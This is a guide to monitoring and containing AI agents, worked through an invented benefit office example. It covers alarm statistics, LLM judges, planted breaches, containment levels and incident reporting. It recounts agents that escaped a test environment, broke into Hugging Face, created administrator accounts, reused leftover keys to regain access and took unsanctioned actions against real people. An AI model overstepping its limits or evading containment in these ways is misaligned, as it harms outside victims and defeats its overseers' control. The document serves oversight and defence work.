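At the 1.2% false-alarm rate that Yuan and colleagues measured, 100,000 harmless calls a day would produce 1,200 false alarms, which would take 40 hours to review at two minutes each. The rate is based on only six false alarms, so the real daily number could be anywhere from about 440 to 2,600. *Parallax* reports no false alarms in 50 legitimate calls for its normal configuration, but that result is also compatible with a rate of almost 6%.

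A perfect score is also weaker evidence when developers have used the test cases to fix the system. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a filter blocked 124 of 132 attacks. After the researchers added rules to close the gaps behind the misses, it blocked all 132. The earlier result, 94%, is the better guide to how the filter will handle new attacks.

An operator can also tolerate far more false alarms if software recovers from them than if each one interrupts a person. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which tests a system that controls what coding agents may ask of a computer's operating system, reports wrongful refusals in 3.42% of harmless tool calls. Only 7.45% of these refusals made the tool fail, because the software usually recovered. At those rates, 100,000 harmless calls would lead to 3,420 wrongful refusals but only about 250 failed calls.

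### Why weekly tests raise more false alarms

Suppose the office tests its audit results every week and raises an alarm whenever they differ from the launch results at the usual 5% level. If nothing ever changes and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

A stricter 1% level lowers this to 41%. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that an ordinary significance test requires a sample size fixed in advance, so repeatedly checking the results before the sample is complete invalidates the test.

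Li reran a conventional test after each new observation in streams of 1,200 items where nothing changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

The office could use a much stricter level each week, but it would then miss a small change that persists for months, because each test uses only that week's data. It needs a method that accumulates evidence across weeks.

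### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up departures from normal. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies one to groups of interacting agents, uses the standard one-sided form:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − μ − k)

Here x(t) is the latest measurement, μ is its normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S(t) starts at 0 and can't go below it. When it reaches a threshold h, the chart raises an alarm and starts again from 0.

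The software company SigmaXL gives 0.5 standard deviations as the typical value of k, which suits detecting a shift of one standard deviation, and its calculator sets h to 5 standard deviations by default. At launch, the weekly outcome audit found 18 wrong decisions in 300, with a standard deviation of about 4.1, so the office uses k = 2 and h = 21. Each week it adds the number of wrong decisions to a running total and subtracts 20, which is 18 plus k.

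| Week | Wrong decisions | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 1 |
| 3 | 19 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 2 |
| 5 | 24 | 6 |
| 6 | 23 | 9 |
| 7 | 25 | 14 |
| 8 | 24 | 18 |
| 9 | 26 | 24: alarm |

The chart raises an alarm because the errors stay high for six weeks in a row. No single week looks alarming, since even 26 errors is less than two standard deviations above normal.

The office can choose k and h using the *average run length*, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. With these settings, a standard approximation gives about 900 weeks between false alarms and about 10 weeks to detect a lasting rise of four errors a week. False alarms will probably be more frequent than that, because error counts are more often far above their average than far below it.

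*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, recommends CUSUM charts for subtle, gradual changes. The office should run one alongside a simpler alarm for sudden breaks. If a model update doubled weekly errors to 36, the sum would reach only 16 in the first week. An alarm for any week with 31 or more errors, about three standard deviations above normal, would probably catch the break a week earlier. The office should also keep μ at its launch value so that a slow decline doesn't shift the baseline.

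### Tests that stay valid at every look

CUSUM charts limit how often false alarms occur on average. An *always-valid* test instead limits the chance of ever raising one, however often someone looks at the results. The simplest kind compares two explanations of the data. Suppose the office wants to know whether the error rate is still 6% or has risen to 12%. It starts with M = 1 and updates M after every audited claim:

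- if the decision is wrong, multiply by 0.12 ÷ 0.06 = 2;
- if it is correct, multiply by 0.88 ÷ 0.94 = 0.936.

M behaves like the stake in a fair bet against the 6% rate. If that rate is right, the average multiplier is 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.936 = 1, so there is no expected gain. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a large win at any time:

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The office audits 60 claims a day, of which three or four would normally be wrong. It raises an alarm when M reaches 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

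| Day | Wrong decisions in 60 | Multiplier for the day | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 7 | 3.88 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.82 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.29 | 23.3: alarm |

The same method can monitor a single run of an agent. *E-valuator* (2025) applies it to the scores a checking model gives after each step. Making those scores accurate on average isn't enough to control false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the corresponding test, in which M compares how likely the scores are in unsuccessful and successful runs.

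This simple version has a weakness for long-term monitoring, because M shrinks while the agent works well. After 20 normal days, M would typically be about 0.00000000002, and the error rate would have to stay at 12% for about 18 days before M reached 20. To limit this, the office can restart the test each month with a threshold of 240. The chance of a false alarm over the year's twelve tests is then at most 12 ÷ 240, or 5%. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which monitors loan-risk models month by month, also uses restarts.

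The guarantee also depends on knowing the normal error rate, which the office estimated at 6% from only 300 claims. If the true rate at launch was 7.5%, the 5% limit no longer applies. The office can protect itself by testing against a slightly higher rate, such as 8%, but it would then miss smaller changes. Li's monitor similarly counts evidence of decline only when quality falls more than five percentage points below its measured baseline.

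A more serious problem is that real data often violate the test's assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used an always-valid monitor to decide when to adjust forecasting models for data such as weather, traffic and electricity use. At a 5% level, in theory, at most about seven of the 135 runs should raise a false alarm. All 135 raised at least one, although nobody had corrupted the data. The same code raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs on artificial data whose order carried no information.

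Some of those alarms may have reflected real changes in weather and traffic. But when Han and Qu fed the complete system artificial data without drift, it still raised alarms in all 60 runs. The monitored scores came from a model that kept adjusting itself, so they did not meet the test's assumptions. The study covers one forecasting design, and the test should work better in an audit of randomly chosen claims. Even there, one misunderstood rule can produce a cluster of errors, and results may differ between busy and quiet days.

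Han and Qu recommend a *null-calibration control*, which means running the monitor on data in which nothing has changed and counting its alarms. The office can use data from a period it has examined and found sound. It runs the monitor once with the claims shuffled, to test the software, and once with them in their original order, to test the assumptions. If only the run in the original order produces many alarms, the office needs a different model of normal variation.

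### Language models as judges

The office could also have a language model read every finished claim and mark each decision correct or wrong. This *judge* is much cheaper than a caseworker, but it makes mistakes, so the office can't simply report its verdicts.

Suppose the judge marks 85% of the week's decisions correct. When the office compares earlier verdicts with caseworkers' answers, it finds that the judge accepts 92% of correct decisions (its *sensitivity*) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its *specificity*). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

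true accuracy = (share marked correct + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this case, the estimated true accuracy is (0.85 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.92 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.887, or about 89%. The judge's errors also make changes in accuracy look smaller. A fall in true accuracy from 94% to 89% would lower the share the judge marks correct by only about three percentage points.

The precision of the corrected figure depends on the human answers used to measure the judge. If the office measured the judge on 200 correct and 100 wrong decisions, the standard error of its estimate is about 3 percentage points. If caseworkers audited 300 random claims without a judge, the standard error would be about 1.8 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they examined gave a more precise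 estimate than the human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even a small model did better than the human labels alone.

*Prediction-powered inference* combines the two sources in a different way:

estimate = judge's average over all claims + average of (human answer − judge's answer) over the audited sample

In this week's audit of 300 random claims, caseworkers find 264 decisions correct and the judge marks 254 correct. The difference is 3.3 percentage points, so the estimate is 85 + 3.3 = 88.3%. If the judge and the caseworkers disagreed on 32 claims, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, no better than the audit alone. A judge that disagreed on only 12 would reduce it to about 1.3 points. Without the judge, caseworkers would have to audit about 650 claims to match that.

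Which method to use depends on where the human answers come from. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives biased results if the share of correct decisions differs between the audited claims and the claims the office wants to measure. Their correction avoids this bias as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. An office that relies on last year's labelled claims should therefore use the correction. The benefit office audits new random claims every week, so it can use prediction-powered inference.

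### When the judge changes

The judge may run on a rented model that its provider can update. If the share of cases marked correct then falls, the cause could be either the agent or the judge. Li's solution is an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of cases with human answers that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the cases never change, any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge.

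Li tested this with a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors, and one rescored for every five items in the stream, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors, and one rescored for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. A small anchor set can therefore lead people to believe that the judge hasn't changed when it has. The study is a preprint by one author, and its streams came from existing datasets, not a live service.

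Li's method never attributed the lenient judge's effect on scores to the system, but this was partly because higher scores could not trigger an alarm for falling quality. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, and on the first dataset the method correctly attributed the change in scores to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

The benefit office keeps 200 settled claims as anchors and has the judge rescore them all whenever the judge's version or instructions change. When the benefit rules change, caseworkers also have to answer the anchor claims again.

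Anchors can't show whether the judge still works on a changed agent. A new version may explain its mistakes more convincingly, and the judge may accept more of them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives the example of software that drafts medical notes. Clinicians might find more notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay the same. The paper proposes CUSUM charts and sequential tests to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge on randomly audited cases. An alarm would not identify the cause, since the judge, the system or the mix of patients could have changed. After any update to the agent, the benefit office should therefore remeasure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the new version's decisions.

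### Planting deviations to test the monitors

The calculation with 84 alarms assumed a detection rate of 95%. The office can't learn this rate from its alarms, because undetected breaches raise no alarm. It has to plant breaches and count how many its monitors find.

Someone outside the monitoring team creates staged claims with invented households and accounts that the ledger will not pay. In one claim, the agent's trace shows it opening an unrelated file. In another, two agents together exceed the weekly ceiling. The office sends the claims through the live monitors and records whether an alarm appeared, how long the alarm took and whether a person recognised the breach. It keeps the list of staged claims secret until the test ends and excludes these claims from its other statistics.

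The formula for random claims also gives the number of breaches to plant. If the monitors find all of 59 planted breaches, the office can be 95% confident that they detect at least 95% of breaches like these. If they find 19 of 20, the true rate could be as low as 75%. When the office adds a rule to catch a breach that its monitors missed, it has to plant different breaches to find out whether detection has improved.

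Slow drift needs its own test. The office can take a copy of last year's audit results, add one extra error in the first month, two in the second and so on, and see when the CUSUM chart raises an alarm. *KAISEN* (2026) describes a similar test that injected drift into data from clinical risk models and tried three alarm thresholds. No threshold detected the drift in every one of the 48 runs. In a smaller set of six runs, each threshold detected four, but the average delay rose from 1.25 time windows at the lowest threshold to 5.25 at the highest. These averages exclude runs with no alarm, so an operator should always report the number of missed detections alongside the average delay.

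Planted breaches also help the office estimate how many real ones it misses. Suppose it plants 60 in a quarter. The software flags 54, but reviewers recognise only 36 of those as breaches, so the whole process detects 60%. If the reviewers confirmed 31 real breaches in the same quarter, the true number was probably nearer 52 (31 ÷ 0.6). It could be higher if real breaches are harder to recognise than planted ones.

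### How alarm fatigue shows

In that example, the software missed six planted breaches and the reviewers dismissed 18 that it had flagged. The reviewers may need better training, or they may have *alarm fatigue*, in which people who see many false alarms stop taking new ones seriously. With 80 false alarms for every four real ones, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 95% of the time.

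The office can tell these explanations apart by comparing busy and quiet weeks. If reviewers recognise 90% of the planted breaches flagged to them in weeks with fewer than 50 alarms but only half in weeks with more than 100, the number of alarms is probably the problem. Poor training would lower the figure in quiet weeks too. Other signs of too many alarms are reviewers closing alarms in batches, writing identical notes on unrelated cases, and closing a growing share of alarms without opening the trace.

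There is little direct evidence on how many alarms about AI agents a person can handle well. Rao and colleagues' workshops did not settle how often to monitor or how to balance automated monitoring with human checks. The office can start from the time its reviewers have. If they have ten hours a week and a proper investigation takes 15 minutes, they can handle 40 alarms a week. The office then has to reduce the 84 alarms with a second check, find more reviewers, or raise the threshold and accept more missed breaches.

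If the office does none of these, the reviewers will probably mute the noisiest rule themselves. The office should treat muting as a change to the baseline that needs a named approver and an expiry date. Otherwise, a limit can remain in the written baseline for months after people have stopped looking at its alarms.

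## What to do when a check fails

When a reviewer confirms that an alarm is real, the agent may still be working. Suppose that at 3:10 p.m. on a Tuesday the benefit office compares its ledger with its gateway and finds three payments that never passed through the gateway. The bank run leaves at 6 p.m. The office has six things to do:

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Limit what the agent can do.
3. Decide whether the mandate, the limits or the line of responsibility failed.
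4. Notify the people affected and anyone else who has to act.
5. Repair the fault.
6. Reapprove the system before it returns to full use.

The order can change in an emergency. The office should never delay stopping an agent to finish copying files, and it may have to warn people before it knows the cause. The incident and all the office's figures are invented.

### Preserving the evidence

Restarting an agent can erase its working memory, and updating it changes the system investigators need to examine. The duty officer therefore saves the traces, the agent's notes and scripts, its instructions, the model version and the list of active credentials. She also asks the provider to keep that model version available. That same day, the people involved write down what they remember.

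According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to have complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour. An office that rents its model can supply the transcripts and interviews, but it needs a contract that requires the provider to help with the rest.

The office also needs a tool that can analyse the evidence. After the July breach, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The staff switched to a model on their own servers, which also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, inside the company. The benefit office shouldn't send its logs to an outside service either, and it should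 test its own analysis tool on an old incident before it needs the tool for a new one.

### Containing the agent in steps

The MI9 monitoring framework has four levels of containment short of switching an agent off.

| Level | What happens to the agent | In the benefit office (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| State-preserving monitoring | It keeps working, with closer recording and human checks on high-risk decisions | A caseworker checks every letter that mentions withdrawal |
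| Planning intervention | It finishes its current tasks but can't start new plans or change its goals | It completes the claims it has open and takes no others |
| Tool restriction | It loses some tools or gets read-only versions | It calculates awards, and caseworkers pay them |
| Execution isolation | It works in a controlled copy where tools return realistic but inert replies | No payment or letter leaves the copy |

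Wang and colleagues reserve termination for critical violations that these levels fail to contain, because an abrupt stop can do damage of its own. A trading agent that stops halfway through a trade may leave its bank exposed to losses. If the benefit agent stops after paying a household but before recording the payment, it may pay again when it restarts.

To help organisations choose a level, the MI9 paper includes an example table that scores five factors from 1 to 3. The factors that matter most to the office are difficulty of recovery and urgency, so it bases its own rule on whether it can undo the harm and how quickly the harm accumulates.

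| | Harm accumulates slowly | Harm accumulates quickly |
|---|---|---|
| The office can undo it | Monitoring: some letters give the wrong opening hours | Planning intervention: hundreds of households a day get needless requests for documents |
| The office can't undo it | Tool restriction: an occasional email tells a landlord a family's former address | Isolation or a full stop: money leaves for accounts that nobody has verified |

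Whether an action can be undone may depend on the time of day. The office can cancel the three payments until 6 p.m. on Tuesday, but after that it may never recover the money. The duty officer therefore holds the payments and stops the agent from making any more. Payments that went through the gateway can still go out on time.

She has to impose this restriction at the ledger, because removing the payment tool at the gateway would achieve little if the agent had already found a way round the gateway. The restriction also has to cover any agents that the agent delegated work to, and anything it created for itself. When OpenAI contained its own agents in July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A day earlier, agents based on a different model had found keys that previous agents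 had left in a storage area and used them to regain administrator access.

Moving up through the levels one at a time can be too slow. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of the platform's later report, counts 7,677 actions by the agents on 11 July alone, or more than five a minute. If irreversible harm is possible, the office should start at a level that prevents the harm and relax the restriction as it learns more.

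The evidence for graded containment is limited. MI9 blocked only about 58% of attempted violations in its synthetic tests. The tests compared MI9 with other monitoring tools, so they do not show whether its four containment levels cause less harm than an immediate stop.

### When stopping does harm

A full halt at the benefit office would delay about 600 payments a day. Some households could wait a week, but others would miss their rent. If the office has no other way to pay them, the duty officer has a strong reason to hesitate before ordering a halt, even when the evidence against the agent is good.

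Replacing the agent completely is unrealistic. At 20 minutes a claim, 800 claims take 267 hours, which would occupy 36 caseworkers all day. The office can plan for two smaller fallbacks:

- *The agent calculates and people pay.* At six minutes each, 600 payments take 60 hours, or eight caseworkers. This is suitable only if the office still trusts the agent's calculations.
- *People handle urgent claims without the agent.* If 120 of the day's claims come from households whose rent is due within three days, deciding them takes 40 hours, or six caseworkers. The other 680 claims wait.

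The fallback must not depend on whatever failed. Caseworkers need their own payment credentials, a current list of urgent households, and a way to calculate awards without the agent. If the council's rules allow it, the office can also repeat a household's last correct payment and adjust the amount later.

Staff have to practise, because people who have spent a year approving an agent's work may have forgotten how to do it themselves. Once a quarter, caseworkers decide 40 real claims with the agent unavailable. Suppose each claim takes 35 minutes in the first rehearsal instead of 20. The 120 urgent claims would then need ten caseworkers, so a plan for six would fail on its first day. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* also recommends drills for security teams, but its advice is general and Kaspersky sells security products.

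A long halt also creates pressure from managers to restart the agent, since 2,040 claims would be waiting after three days. The office should include the cost of clearing that backlog in its plan, or it may restart the agent before anyone has repaired it.

### What each operator could see in July 2026

The Hugging Face incident shows how much can go wrong after an alarm is raised and before the system is stopped. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for material to help them complete the tests.

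| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop | |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents had taken control of an internal server; they rebuild it, and testing resumes | |
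| 11–13 July | Nobody has connected the agents with Hugging Face | Agents compromise production systems; several security tools give signals; staff cut network access |
| 16–17 July | Staff contact Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data is affected | The company discloses the attack, without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads responders to stop the tests, find the link and inform Hugging Face | Staff confirm that credentials found by OpenAI match stolen ones |
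| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | |

Hugging Face could see the harm from the attack but not its source. Its tools produced signals during the attack, which ran over a weekend, but noze reports that nobody raised the signals' priority enough for staff to connect them in time. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

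OpenAI had the opposite problem, because it held the records of the runs but did not know that they had harmed anyone. Even the alert on 19 July was about activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role in the attack.

The earlier alert is more troubling because the monitoring worked, but the information did not reach people who would act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, responders already knew that agents were using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. But by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of those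 messages even after the outage late on 4 July.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI tested it on an incident it had already studied. A page alone would also not have been enough, because staff received an alert on 27 June, investigated it and let the test continue.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security test in which agents had access to the live internet. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only the vigilance of outsiders prevented it.

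On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, so it had continued for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it admits that it was too slow to reconsider its old decision to allow internet access as models improved.

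An operator should record the time from the first bad action to the alert, from the alert to containment, and from discovery to notification. If AISI published only its one-hour response time, readers might think its detection was as good as its response. Similarly, OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role on the day it found the link, but this was a week after the attack had ended.

### Who may stop the agent

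In the benefit office, any caseworker may put a single claim on hold. The duty officer may remove a tool or stop the agent, at any hour and on reasonable suspicion. She does not need consent from the payments manager, the agent's team, the supplier or the head of benefits, but must tell them afterwards. Only the head of benefits may allow a restart.

Stopping should require less evidence than restarting. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects the teams it pages to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June staff had apparently looked for a reason to stop the test and not found one, whereas the new rule would have required them to prove that it was safe to continue. In August OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

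Thirty minutes is a reasonable limit on Tuesday afternoon, because the duty officer would have more than two hours left before the bank run. But agents working at the pace of those on 11 July would take about 160 more actions in that time, so the limit has to depend on how fast the agent can do harm. For the fastest agents, software should pause the activity first and let a person decide whether to resume it.

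The office can't stop the agent for every alarm, because the office's automatic check produced 84 alarms a week, of which about four were real. For most alarms, holding the claim in question is enough. The office stops the agent completely only for events on a short written list, including payments outside the gateway and any sign that the agent has altered its own log.

A stop control has to reach every copy of the agent. OpenAI's responders reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the affected family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The office keeps a list of the agent's copies and scheduled jobs and includes them in its stop tests.

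Commercial pressure can weaken this authority without anyone formally removing it. A supplier paid per closed claim loses money during a halt, and its contract may require several days' notice before a suspension. A manager who has promised faster decisions may ask the duty officer to wait until the end of the month. If the officer stops the agent over a false alarm, everyone sees the delay and knows who caused it, whereas a leak she prevents may go unnoticed. After a few false alarms, she may start waiting until she is certain before she stops the agent.

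The same pressure can influence the design of the software. When events reach MI9 too late for it to put them in order, it may miss a violation, but Wang and colleagues say it will never halt legitimate work. They call this guarantee critical for adoption by companies and argue that a wrongful halt is often the worse error. That may be true when the missed violation is an agent opening one unnecessary file, but not when it reveals a family's address to a violent former partner. An operator should ask its supplier which error the product is designed to avoid.

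The technical report contains no evidence that commercial pressure influenced OpenAI's decision on 27 June. The office can still protect its duty officer against such pressure. Its contract allows immediate suspension without a penalty, and her appraisal is based on what she knew at the time, not on how the alarm turned out. The office also records every decision *not* to stop, with a name and a reason, and someone outside the agent's team reviews these decisions each week.

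### Finding out what failed

Each kind of failure needs a different repair.

| What failed | Typical evidence | Repair | A repair that would not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The agent stayed within its limits, but eligible households lost out | A new target, such as the time from first application to first payment | Removing the payment tool, because the agent could still persuade households to withdraw |
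| Limits | The agent did, or could do, something that nobody authorised | Narrower permissions, enforced where the agent can't get round them | A new target, because the unauthorised route would stay open |
| Responsibility | Nobody who answered for the action knew about it and could stop it | A new owner with the time, information and power to act | Adding a name to the record, because that person still couldn't intervene |

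By 4:45 on Tuesday, the office has traced the three payments to a scheduled job that used the agent's credential. A member of the agent's team had written it to send payments straight to the ledger whenever the gateway was slow, so that claims would still close within five days. He left the previous week, and nobody has reviewed his jobs. When the gateway slowed down that day, the job ran for the first time. All three payments are correct, so the payments manager releases them before the bank run.

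In this case all three conditions failed. The ledger accepted payments that had skipped the gateway, the job had no current owner, and the target had given a well-meaning employee a reason to bypass a control. The old job would keep running if the office only changed the target, and if it only deleted the job, someone might write another one the next time the gateway slowed down.

### Whom to tell, and by when

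The first notice should go out before the investigation is complete. Hugging Face published its disclosure three days after the attack ended, while it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. The company explained what it knew and what it was still assessing, and advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI updated its original announcement on 29 July and 26 August (OpenAI, 2026). An early notice helps people protect themselves, as long as the sender corrects it when the facts change.

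The EU AI Act divides the duty to report between the operator and the provider. Article 26(5) requires the operator of a high-risk system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the operator has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

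Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. As adopted in 2024, it sets these outer limits, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the operator becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

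The provider has to report sooner if it establishes that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authority, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. If an operator can't reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the operator instead.

The deadline starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident, so an operator with poor monitoring gets more time. A delay like the 84 days in the Medicare case would not necessarily break a 15-day limit, because most of those days passed before OpenAI knew of the access. The definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.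 Three correct payments outside the gateway would not qualify, but withdrawal letters might if the households that lost benefits were mainly older or disabled.

The operator's duties, like the Act's logging duties, start on 2 December 2027 for benefits systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73's original start date was 2 August 2026, but the article covers only high-risk systems, so it should have no practical effect on a benefits system before December 2027.

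The office needs its own, lower threshold for telling people. It contacts a household the same day if an error has cost the household money or disclosed its data, and it tells the supplier within a day about any fault that could affect other customers.

### Reapproving the system

OpenAI's experience in early July shows the danger of restarting too soon. Responders rebuilt the compromised server, removed shared credentials and blocked the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. Within minutes of midnight (UTC) that night, an agent had reached the internet again. The repairs had dealt with known routes, but agents kept looking for others. After the breach, OpenAI began deciding separately for each kind of work whether to allow it again and under which restrictions. It did not automatically clear even the lower-risk security tests.

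The benefit office begins reapproval by listing the conditions in its baseline that have to change. After Tuesday's incident there are three:

- The ledger rejects any payment request without the gateway's signature. A failed daily test of this rule stops payments.
- The five-day target excludes time when the gateway is unavailable, so staff gain nothing by going round it.
- Every scheduled job has a current owner who can stop it, and a job stops automatically when its owner leaves.

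The office then retests the agent, as it would after any other change, and tries to send a payment that bypasses the gateway. The review lead confirms the results, and the duty officer confirms that she can stop every job. The head of benefits signs the new baseline, and the council's external auditor countersigns it because the head of benefits also set the target that encouraged the bypass. For the first two weeks, the agent may pay only a tenth of claims, about 80 a day, and caseworkers pay the rest.

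None of these changes alters an alarm threshold. Raising the threshold is the easiest way to stop an alarm that keeps sounding, and each increase can look reasonable. Suppose the office raises its limit for closures due to unanswered letters from 6% to 8%, then 10%, then 12%, each time because the current rate seems normal. At 3,640 closures a week, the number of households that could lose their claims this way each week without setting off an alarm would double, from about 218 to 437.

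Some changes to a limit are justified. When the office replaced its original limit of eight wrong decisions in 200, it relied on the launch audit, which it had carried out before the agent's accuracy fell. A proposal based only on figures collected after the alarm deserves much more suspicion, because the fault may have affected those figures.

Anyone who wants to raise a threshold has to show that the new one would still have caught past failures and the breaches the office planted in its tests. If the real reason is a shortage of reviewers, they must say so in the proposal and estimate how many more breaches the office will miss. Someone who is not responsible for meeting the closure target makes the decision. For three months after the threshold is raised, the old one keeps running in the background, and the external auditor receives a list of every alarm it would have raised.
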